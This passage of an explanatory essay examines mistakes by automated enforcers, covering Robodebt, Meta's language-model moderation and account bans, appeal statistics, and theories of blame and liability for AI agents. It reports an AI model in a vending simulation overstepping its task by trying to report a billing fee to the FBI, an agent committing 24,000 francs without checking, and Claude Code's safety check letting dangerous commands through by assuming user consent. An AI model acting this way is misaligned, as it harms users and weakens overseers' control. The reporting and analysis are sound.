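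Counting every arguable reading as correct also hides unfairness. Suppose members submit a hundred posts like the one about statins, and the agent removes fifty of them at random. Removing such a post and leaving it up are both defensible, so the agent scores 100 percent. It would get the same score if it removed the posts of new members and left up those of the owners' friends. An auditor that checks one decision at a time cannot detect this. The owners would have to compare how the agent treats similar posts.

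But the index may be too strict when an agent follows a rule's purpose. Under the index, a removal is indefensible if the post complies with the rule's literal terms. According to Horne, Rules Hub judges posts by the "intent" of a rule, so it could remove a post that evades the wording and fail the audit for doing what the moderators wanted. The auditor should therefore receive both the rules and the moderators' instruction to follow the rules' intent.

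The Defensibility Index is still useful for finding decisions that the rules cannot support. To judge whether an agent is careful, owners should count robustly and plausibly defensible removals separately, then check whether the agent had time to ask before making the plausibly defensible ones. An agent can score 95 percent by leaving unclear posts for the owners or by guessing, and an agent that leaves them for the owners is much more trustworthy.

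## What has happened when automated enforcers made mistakes?

An owner who audits a forum agent has the rule, the post and the agent's decision. When a platform or a government makes a mistake, outsiders usually have only the decision and the organisation's own explanation of it. In many recent cases, they can't tell whether the software got a fact wrong, misread the rule, or had a coding error that made it do something its makers never intended.

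### Robodebt

The best-documented case comes from Australia and involved no language model. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover what it thought were welfare overpayments. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, could compel officials and ministers to testify and hand over documents. It published its findings in 2023 as the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

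The benefit people could claim depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had annual figures. When those figures didn't match what someone had told the welfare agency, the system asked the person to explain. If they couldn't produce payslips, which were often several years old, the system spread their income evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year. It then calculated a debt from the average.

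This could create a debt where none existed. Suppose, for simplicity, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses the job and claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. They owe nothing. But their income averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year, which would entitle them to only $50. The system would bill them for the other $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total.

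The software did what its designers wanted, and the underlying mistake was about the law. The scheme treated average income as enough to prove a debt, when the law required using the income people actually had in each fortnight. Each false debt also contained a mistake of fact, because the system counted income the person had not earned in that fortnight. Payslips from one person would have corrected that person's debt, but the system would have gone on averaging everyone else's income. Some of the debts were probably accurate, because some people did earn the same amount all year, but the scheme had no good grounds for claiming those either.

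In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for claiming a debt from Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken. A judge in a later class action found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Part of this is hard to call a mistake. According to the commission, lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it continued the scheme, which Holmes called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". An official who knew about the advice could hardly claim an honest mistake, though a junior officer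 who processed the debts might.

### A $2 fee and the FBI

A language model can make a mistake about the law on its own. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, of the AI testing company Andon Labs, had models run a vending machine business for months of simulated time. The models ordered stock by email, set prices and paid $2 a day to operate the machine.

In one run of a simulation, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the job of selling snacks but made itself an enforcer by trying to report a supposed crime. It believed that its orders had arrived when they had not. When restocking failed, the model decided that the business was finished and believed it had closed the business. The simulation had no way to do this, so the daily fee continued. The model mistook the charges for theft from a closed account and tried to report them to the FBI as a cybercrime.

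This was mostly a mistake of fact. If the model had treated the business as still open, it would presumably have classified the $2 as an ordinary cost. But it also seems to have made a mistake of law. Even if the business had closed, a company that keeps charging a former customer $2 a day has most likely made a billing error, which few people would call a cybercrime.

Nobody was harmed, because the business and its emails were simulated. The model also dates from 2024, so the run is weak evidence of how often current systems do this. It is still a useful warning that a good average can hide a failure like this one. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of more than twice as much money as the one person who tried the same task.

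### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

The largest recent change in automated enforcement is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models.

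By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to automate at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of the year. It told the newspaper that its models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10 percent more violations. Some employees warned that the shift was happening too fast and with too little oversight.

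The 13 percent figure is hard to interpret without the human reviewers' error rate. If reviewers get 10 percent of decisions wrong, the models get 8.7 percent wrong, but if reviewers get only 2 percent wrong, the models get about 1.7 percent wrong. The figure also combines mistakes about posts with mistakes about rules, so the models could be better than the reviewers at understanding a post's content and worse at interpreting the rules.

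The gains are probably uneven too. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, Meta found that its new systems made over 60 percent fewer mistakes than its review teams. The average reduction was 13 percent, so the gains elsewhere were probably much smaller, and the systems may have made more mistakes than the review teams in some categories. However, the two figures may come from different kinds of tests.

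Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only after it has consistently done better than current methods. This is a sensible safeguard against careless mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a misreading that the experienced reviewers share.

### Why did Instagram suspend No Kings?

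No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, held events across the United States on 17 October 2026 to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Instagram took the coalition's account offline for roughly 90 minutes. The organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

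That evening Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, apologised and called the suspension an error. He said accounts that post, share or comment very frequently can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, besides livestreaming to thousands of people.

The next day Stone gave a different explanation. He said Meta's network security systems had detected "a Claude tool" reading profiles, posts and hashtags, and that its activity had risen about fourfold in bursts on the day of the protests. His first explanation had been about publishing posts, not reading other people's.

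Each explanation implies a different kind of mistake. If the system counted a handful of posts as a flood, it made a mistake of fact or had a bug. If it counted correctly but its limit was too low for a national protest, it applied a badly chosen rule as written, like the forum agent whose owners had banned every question about professional advice. If someone connected to the account was using an AI tool to collect data, the system may have correctly detected a breach of Meta's restrictions on automated data collection. The mistake would then be choosing the wrong penalty, or not having a person check before suspending a prominent account during a protest.

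The cause is therefore unknown. Neither explanation mentions a language model interpreting a content rule, so this widely reported case may not involve Meta's new reviewers.

Meta's Oversight Board (2026), which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, also treated the suspension as an enforcement error and thought Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught it. The board could not see why No Kings was not in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives important civic organisations a human review before a decision with severe consequences. That criticism applies whichever explanation is right.

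Legum suspects a political motive and lists other actions against critics of Trump that Meta called mistakes, including the suspension of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. Meta did not answer when Legum asked whether the administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings. This list alone can't show bias, because it leaves out any wrongful suspensions of Trump's supporters. But Meta changed its explanation overnight, which gives people a reason to suspect a pretext, and only Meta has the logs that could show whether they are right.

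### Lula's accounts in Brazil

On 10 October, Wallace reports, the re-election campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta's algorithms and AI restrictions favoured his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later it found Meta's first response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate.

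Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. It gave the court a list of 17 measures. Under one of them, a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta's staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had also treated it unfairly. Lula won the runoff on 25 October. By early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

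The complaints covered several problems, including a translation error. Users had written "Flávio futuro presidiário", meaning that Bolsonaro would go to prison, and Meta's automatic translation turned this into "future president". This is a mistake of fact, much like the forum agent's mistranslation of a Spanish post, although translating a comment does not enforce a rule.

The restrictions on Lula's advertising are harder to classify. The Oversight Board described them as overenforcement of Meta's fraud policies. A system might have mistaken the president's real advertisements for scams that used his name, which would be a mistake of fact. It might have identified the advertisements correctly but applied the fraud rules too broadly. Or a bug might have caused a restriction that no rule called for, which would fit Meta's explanation best.

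Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined the claim that they were technical. The difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't rule out a bug, since campaigns that use their accounts differently can trigger different faults. The court also required Meta to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate, which could have provided better evidence, but the prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied.

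### What counts as a technical error?

Meta gave a similar explanation in India after posts by news outlets disappeared from Facebook in several states in August 2026. According to Kerala Kaumudi's *Facebook posts disappear across states, Meta attributes removals to technical error* (2026), the company told police that a technical error during an update to its AI software had caused the removals and that nobody had directed them. Meta restored the posts.

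On that account, this was a coding error. But updating a language model or editing its prompt can also change how the model interprets a rule. If an updated model had interpreted a ban on graphic violence as covering news reports about violence, Meta could still have called the result a technical error, because the term rules out little besides a deliberate human decision.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a clearer example, a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company called a very brief period. The classification is again Meta's own, but the company had less reason to choose a convenient label because the problem had attracted little attention.

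A case at TikTok looks more like a misreading. Legum reports that TikTok permanently banned the distributor of *Musk*, a critical documentary about Elon Musk, from advertising the film. TikTok's rules forbid advertisements that refer to current "executive, legislative, or judicial public officials", but Musk holds no public office. If TikTok relied on this rule, it made either a mistake of law, by stretching "public officials" to cover a politically powerful businessman, or a mistake of fact, by believing that he still had a government post. It is also unclear whether software or a person made the decision.

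### Accounts that disappeared

A wrongful ban usually does much more damage than the wrongful removal of content. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed and lost a week later, and Meta told her she could not ask for another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that reported the case.

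Nothing public shows what in the Hansons' accounts looked fraudulent to Meta, so the type of mistake is unknown. In a clearer case from the same investigation, Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts. If they posted such material, the system was right about the rule and the content but wrong about who was responsible, which is a mistake of fact. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta's staff, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

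Meta replied that its older tools had issued all five bans the newspaper asked about. If so, the bans are evidence about automated enforcement but not about language models. Meta's claim that people make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account is less convincing. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated, and more than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review of appeals, among other things. Meta could clear this up by telling each user whether a person had looked at the case.

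The Oversight Board heard many similar complaints when it considered its first account ban. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026, reports that the Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Many came from people who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or had never received a reason. Some said that Meta had accused them of sharing child sexual exploitation content when they had posted nothing like it. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts before the bans.

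The board did not investigate these claims, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments don't measure how often Meta is wrong, but they do show how often users cannot tell what Meta thinks they did. Board member Michael McConnell wrote that the bans were "not only inexplicable: unexplained", as quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

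The ban that the board reviewed was correct. The account's owner had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted on these threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, so the serious mistake was a false negative, a failure to enforce a rule that someone had broken. The board upheld the ban but had concerns about due process, including Meta's vague standards for when a single violation justifies a permanent ban.

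It also found that Meta's published rules contradict each other. On one page, users may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes; on another, the threshold is ten. A system that imposed the penalty after five strikes would be following one page and violating the other, so nobody could fairly call that a misreading until Meta decides which page is right.

The Oversight Board wants platforms to tell users what part automation played in a penalty. Without that information, neither users nor researchers can separate automated mistakes from human ones. The board's own cases will not provide it soon. Its next case about a disabled account, announced in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), again began with a human reviewer's decision.

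### How often is Meta wrong?

Meta publishes an estimate of the share of its removals that are correct, which it calls precision. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. So roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook, and one in twelve or thirteen on Instagram, was wrong.

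The company also says that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of all content. The two figures are compatible. Meta removed less than 1 percent of posts in the third quarter of 2025, so if about a tenth of those removals were wrong, it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all posts. The smaller figure describes the risk to a typical post, while the larger one is more relevant to someone deciding whether to appeal a removal.

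Even a small error rate can affect many people. Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items each quarter. If the company wrongly removed 0.01 percent of 100 billion items, it would make 10 million mistakes.

In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta put precision in the third quarter of 2025 at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. These numbers are a little higher than the earlier ones, especially for Instagram, which is a mildly encouraging sign that the move to language models helped. But Meta has changed other things since the earlier figures, and the new ones cover decisions by people and older systems as well as by the new models.

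Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of removed content according to Meta's policies, sometimes with two people on each item and a third to break ties. The result depends on reviewers interpreting the policies correctly. It also doesn't show whether a system misunderstood a joke or the rule about jokes. Because it measures removed content, it provides little evidence about the accuracy of account bans.

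### What appeals can measure

Appeals seem to offer a more independent check. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, users can contest a platform's moderation decisions through the platform itself. Users have contested about 165 million decisions this way, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million, about 30 percent.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases it could review.

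Both figures count only contested decisions, and people are more likely to contest a decision they believe is wrong, so neither figure is an error rate for AI. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 90,000 of them wrongly, an error rate of 9 percent. Users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform correctly reverses 15,000. The reversal rate is 30 percent, more than three times the error rate, yet only a sixth of the mistakes have been corrected and the other 75,000 wrongly removed posts stay down.

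The figures also mix decisions by software with decisions by people. Some complaints are about posts that a platform refused to remove, so a reversal can mean that the platform had enforced a rule too little. A reversal also does not always mean that the original decision was a mistake. A user may supply a fact that the platform did not have, such as proof that they own a photograph, or the platform may restore a harmless post because that is easier than arguing about it.

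A low reversal rate can also be misleading. If the system that reviews appeals misreads the rule the same way the original enforcer did, it will probably uphold nearly all the wrongful removals.

The 59 percent figure also comes from the small and persistent minority of people who take a dispute to an outside body. Many of their cases may involve unclear rules, and the Appeals Centre can disagree with a defensible reading. The figure is still good evidence that outside review changes many results, and that platforms should not treat their own rejection of an appeal as proof that they were right. To estimate how often AI enforcers misread rules, someone would have to take a random sample of automated decisions and record the cause of each mistake.

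### Claude Code's permission check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage automated check that decides whether Claude Code may run a command. A fast filter first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. A second stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged and makes the final decision.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
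|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17 percent figure is the most worrying and the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

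Anthropic looked at what went wrong in these misses, so they are easier to classify than almost any of the errors at Meta. In most of those it examined, the check recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the check would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The check misread the scope of a casual instruction, not a written rule. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

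Later tests gave lower miss rates. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, the check missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers, while the testers missed 86 percent. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the gap may be smaller in practice. In a separate test against deliberate attacks, the check missed 12 percent at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

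The 0.4 percent in the table is the share of harmless actions that Anthropic's check blocks, while Meta's 9 percent is the share of its removals that are wrong. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's check is more than twenty times as accurate. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the check has the error rates in the first two rows of the table. Out of 100,000 actions, it would correctly block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 400 harmless ones, so more than four in five of its blocks would be wrong. That may be acceptable for a programming agent, which can usually find another way to do the task after a mistaken block, but it would be intolerable for a system that deletes people's accounts.

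## Can an AI agent be excused, and who answers for its mistake?

An excuse protects a person from blame for doing something wrong. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast has made an error, but it needs no excuse because nobody would blame it. If an AI agent is more like the alarm than like a human moderator, it makes no sense to ask whether it had an excuse for removing a member's post. We should say that it got the rule wrong and fix the agent.

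This objection is right about punishment, but an excuse is also evidence about whether the mistake will happen again. If a moderator removed a doctor story because the forum's help page wrongly banned such stories, the owners have no reason to expect more mistakes of this kind once they correct the page. They can draw the same conclusion about an agent without deciding whether anyone could blame it. An agent that had the correct page and still misread a plain rule will probably misread it again. Calling an agent "excused" can simply mean that a careful agent with the same time and information could have made the same mistake.

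Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, define an excuse for artificial agents without referring to feelings or guilt. An agent has no excuse for passing over an action that would have prevented a bad outcome if that action would have turned out at least as well as its actual choice, whatever everyone else did. Otherwise the agent had some reason for its choice, and that reason is its excuse.

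On the forum, the agent can't be sure how the owners will rule on the statin post. If they decide that the advice rule covers it, leaving it up turns out worse than removing it, so the accuser can't just say that the agent should have left it up. But the accuser could say that the agent should have asked the owners. If they answer quickly and don't mind the interruption, asking works at least as well as removing the post under either ruling. The agent has no excuse for removing the strangest-advice post, because leaving it up is better on any reading the rule can support.

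*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) suggests that AI systems might bear more responsibility for their beliefs than people do. Philosophers who excuse people for bad beliefs often argue that we can't choose what to believe, or that we have too little time, memory and reasoning power to do better. Ma and Valton think these excuses apply less to AI systems, which process information faster, hold more in memory and might be able to delete a belief at will. They accept that present systems lack the kind of agency that responsibility requires, so for now the designers or deployers will generally have to answer for their mistakes.

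An AI enforcer can't be excused for forgetfulness under their argument, but a large memory doesn't help it much in deciding what "advice" means.

### Do people blame machines?

People may blame AI agents whether or not philosophers think they should. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this in an online experiment with 513 people in the United States. Each person read one version of a story in which Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season left many local people with serious health problems, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was,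 how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

Blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on which type of agent Jarvis was. Knowledge explained about 22 percent of the variation in blame that the other factors left over, while the type of agent explained about 4 percent. People thought the action about equally wrong for all three agents. They were also about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the human did, even when the researchers offered a weaker phrase, such as "had information".

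The robot did receive somewhat less blame than the human in most versions, especially when people fell ill. A robot that knew about the pollution received less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that real harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. The finding is uncertain because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047) and each of the twelve versions had only about 43 readers.

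These results suggest that people excuse an ignorant robot much as they excuse an ignorant employee. But Jarvis was ignorant of a fact, and nobody in the story misread a rule. People might be less forgiving of a robot that knew about the pollution and thought the law allowed it. Stuart and Kneer also acknowledge that even if people blame robots, this doesn't show that robots deserve it.

### Putting a number on blame

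Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a measure of blame that runs from 0 to 1 and could apply to people and machines alike. It compares what the agent did with something else it could have done:

Blame = (probability of harm from the actual choice − probability of harm from the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

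If the alternative would not have made the harm less likely, the blame is zero. If the alternative would have cost no more than what the agent did, the extra cost is zero. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. An agent's degree of blame for a harm is the highest figure any alternative produces. The cost term covers cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few of us would blame Bob much, even though his choice determined whether Tom died.

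In the statin example, the agent was 72 percent sure that the post broke the rule, so removing it had a 0.28 probability of being wrong. If the agent asked the owners first, it would remove the post only if they confirmed its reading, which was 80 percent likely. It would then still have a 10 percent chance of being wrong about the member's plans, so the probability of a wrongful removal would be 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. The table assumes that asking takes one unit of the owners' time, that the other choices take none, and that N is 10. It ignores any harm the post does while the owners decide.

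| Choice | Probability of a wrongful removal | Blame for a wrongful removal | Probability that a violation stays up | Blame for a violation that stays up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it up | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ask, then decide | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.28 in the first row comes from comparing removal with leaving the post up. Comparing removal with asking gives (0.28 − 0.08) × 9 ÷ 10, or 0.18, and the definition uses the higher figure. The owners need to look at both blame columns, because an agent that never removed anything would have a perfect score in one of them.

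These figures rely on the agent's own beliefs, which is not always fair. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had. So the formula can express both the honest test and the reasonable test. Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure that the advice rule covers funny stories. By its own estimate, its blame for removing the strangest-advice post is 0.01. If a careful reader would have given that reading only a 5 percent chance, the blame is 0.95. The formula doesn't specify whose probabilities to use, though the result depends almost entirely on that choice.

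The owners also get a blame score. Suppose a new agent has a 30 percent chance of removing doctor stories, and a trial on old posts would reduce this to 3 percent at a cost of two units. With N at 10, the owners' blame for skipping the trial is 0.27 × 0.8, or about 0.22. A high score for the agent doesn't lower the owners' score, since the two need not add up to one. But owners could lower their own score to about 0.01 by setting N at 2.1, so someone else should choose N.

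The definition works less well for groups. If every fisherman expects the others to overfish, each bears little blame for the collapse of the stock, because his own restraint would not have saved it. A moderator who approves the agent's removals and an appeals team that upholds them could each make the same argument. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the whole group as a single agent. The group could have prevented the harm, so its blame score is close to 1. They leave open how to divide that blame among the members.

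### Innocent agents and employees

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through someone blameless. If a doctor hands a nurse a syringe of poison and says it is medicine, the nurse who injects it is an "innocent agent", and the doctor is as guilty as if he had given the injection himself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, call an AI system the "quintessential" innocent agent, because it can do the act but can't have a guilty mind. The doctrine would suit a case where someone deliberately used an enforcer to commit a crime. It won't cover most misreadings, because the person behind the innocent agent must have the mental state that the crime requires, and owners whose agent misreads "advice" usually didn't want that to happen.

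An employer must pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But the employer isn't liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic", such as using the delivery van for a private trip to the coast. Someone who hires an independent contractor, specifying the result but not the method, generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods either. Mukherjee and Chang point out that, strictly, none of this applies to AI, because in law an agent and its principal must both be legal persons and must both consent.

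Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses these rules as analogies. In one example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares Heyneman to the client of an independent contractor, so the loss should fall mainly on whoever built or supplied an agent that could make such a commitment without checking. If an agent abandons its user's aim altogether, Yao treats this as a frolic and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product.

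A misreading is rarely a frolic, because the agent is still doing the job its owners gave it. An agent that removes doctor stories is doing that job badly, like a bus driver who misreads the timetable. The owners are more like an employer than a contractor's client, because they write the rule and the prompt and can inspect every removal. The employment analogy also gives them better incentives, since under the contractor analogy they could reduce their liability by writing vaguer prompts. Yao partly addresses this problem by letting users share the fault if they knowingly give an agent blanket authority.

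### The city that couldn't plead good faith

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980). In April 1972 the city manager of Independence, Missouri, dismissed the police chief, George Owen, without a hearing, while a city councilman was publicly accusing him of misconduct. About two months later, the Supreme Court clarified that public employees have a right to a hearing when a dismissal damages their reputation. A federal appeals court found that the city had violated Owen's rights but excused the city because its officials could not have predicted that ruling.

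The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Officials sued personally can plead good faith, but the city could not use its officials' good faith as a defense. Justice Brennan reasoned that victims would otherwise often go without a remedy, and that it was fairer to spread the loss among taxpayers. He added that the threat of damages would encourage cities to adopt rules and training that prevent unintentional mistakes. Justice Powell objected in dissent that cities would have to pay for failing to predict what courts would decide.

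*Owen* covers local governments, not private forums, and a city is still liable only for its own policies and customs, not for every employee's mistake. That limit would probably protect a city less if it used an AI enforcer. One officer's misreading of a parking rule is hard to call city policy. But if one system with one prompt issues every parking fine, its reading of the rule is effectively the city's policy, especially if people have complained and the city has not changed the prompt.

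### Standards that need no state of mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that companies could escape liability by using AI wherever the law requires a bad intention. They propose objective standards instead. The law could treat an AI system as intending the foreseeable results of its actions, or require the people who design and use it to take reasonable care. They also argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one.

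This principle is a sensible minimum for a platform that replaces its reviewers with a language model, but it may not be enough. A human reviewer who misreads a rule affects the posts in one queue, while a model can repeat the same misreading across the whole platform, so a platform that takes only as much care over the model as it took over each reviewer is being careless.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. They want the law to require companies to design agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. This would supplement liability for the people behind the agent, and they think it would be most useful where that liability is weak. Their main example is government, because immunity often protects both the state and its officials from paying for unlawful acts.

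A law-following agent that understood Australian welfare law would have refused to send the Robodebt notices. But the proposal depends on agents reading the law correctly. An agent that misreads a statute could block a lawful payment or carry out an unlawful order that it thinks is lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that future agents will be able to consult lawyers in hard cases, but this would help only if the agent recognised that the case was hard.

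If agents had legal duties of their own, asking whether they had an excuse for breaching them would be less strange, but holding the agents liable would still make little sense. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers penalties such as disabling an agent or confiscating its assets, and doubts that they would deter it, since its motives may be quite unlike those of a person or a company. Developers may also be reluctant to build in penalties that could cost them money.

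### Evidence of human fault

Mukherjee and Chang propose treating an AI system's design as evidence about the people who made and used it. The goal they gave the system is evidence of what they intended. Its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. For example, if the forum agent's log showed only 72 percent confidence in its removals, owners who never opened the log could not claim that the mistakes were unforeseeable.

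To decide how much care is enough, they borrow a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which people are careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose testing the agent on old posts would take $100 of the owners' time. Without the test, there is a 30 percent chance that the agent will remove 300 harmless posts before anyone notices, and each removal would cost members $2. The expected harm is 0.3 × $600, or $180, so skipping the test is careless if the test would have caught the problem.

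Mukherjee and Chang find no fault when neither a reasonable inquiry nor the system's own output would have revealed the risk. This is fair, but an agent that confidently misreads a rule leaves no warning in its log. The agent that is 99 percent sure about doctor stories therefore produces less evidence against its owners than the one that hesitates over statins, so courts would need to take the duty of reasonable inquiry seriously.

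Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for the system's design. Before any high-risk action, the agent must describe its plan and get confirmation. It must show how certain it is and where its information comes from, and check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals. The company that controls the logs must keep them in a form that reveals tampering. If logs are missing, a court may assume they would have hurt that company's case. This would matter in disputes like the one over the No Kings suspension, where only Meta has the logs.

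A judge could check for these features without understanding machine learning. But Yao counts any action that affects third parties as high-risk, and everything an AI enforcer does affects someone else. Taken literally, the standard would require a person to approve every post removal. It works better for personal assistants like Heyneman's. For enforcers, it would have to distinguish removing a post that the owners can restore in seconds from removing an account that they can't.

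### California bars one defence

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code rules out a deployer's simplest defense. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill that added the section, AB 316, became law on 13 October 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 316*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

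The section creates no new duty. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) notes that people were already responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still present other defences, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. A company that wrongly bans a shopkeeper's account can argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the misreading, but not that the AI did it. In practice these arguments may be hard to tell apart, because "nobody could have predicted what the system would do" is close to "the system did it on its own". Courts could separate them by asking what tests the company ran.

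The question will never come up for many wrongful removals, because a federal law, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, usually protects American platforms from lawsuits over posts they take down, whether a person or an agent made the decision.

### If the agent has an excuse, does its deployer?

Excusing the agent should not by itself excuse the deployer. The agent's excuse depends on the time and documents it had, but the deployer chose those documents and had weeks to test the agent.

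The agent's excuse often counts against the deployer. The agent that enforced last month's rule had a good excuse because the owners forgot to update its prompt. If a rule is so unclear that careful readers would disagree, whoever wrote it could have made it clearer. But an agent may also have no excuse for a bizarre misreading that its owners couldn't have foreseen, even after testing it on hundreds of old posts. Those owners deserve little blame for the first removal, but much more if they ignore the complaints that follow.

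But sometimes neither the agent nor its deployer is to blame. Suppose a hacker gets past reasonable security and changes the forum's help page, and the agent follows the false version. Both the agent and the forum's owners have an excuse. Similarly, a traffic authority isn't careless if it sets its cameras to apply a reading of a statute that every lawyer it consulted supported, even if a court later rejects that reading.

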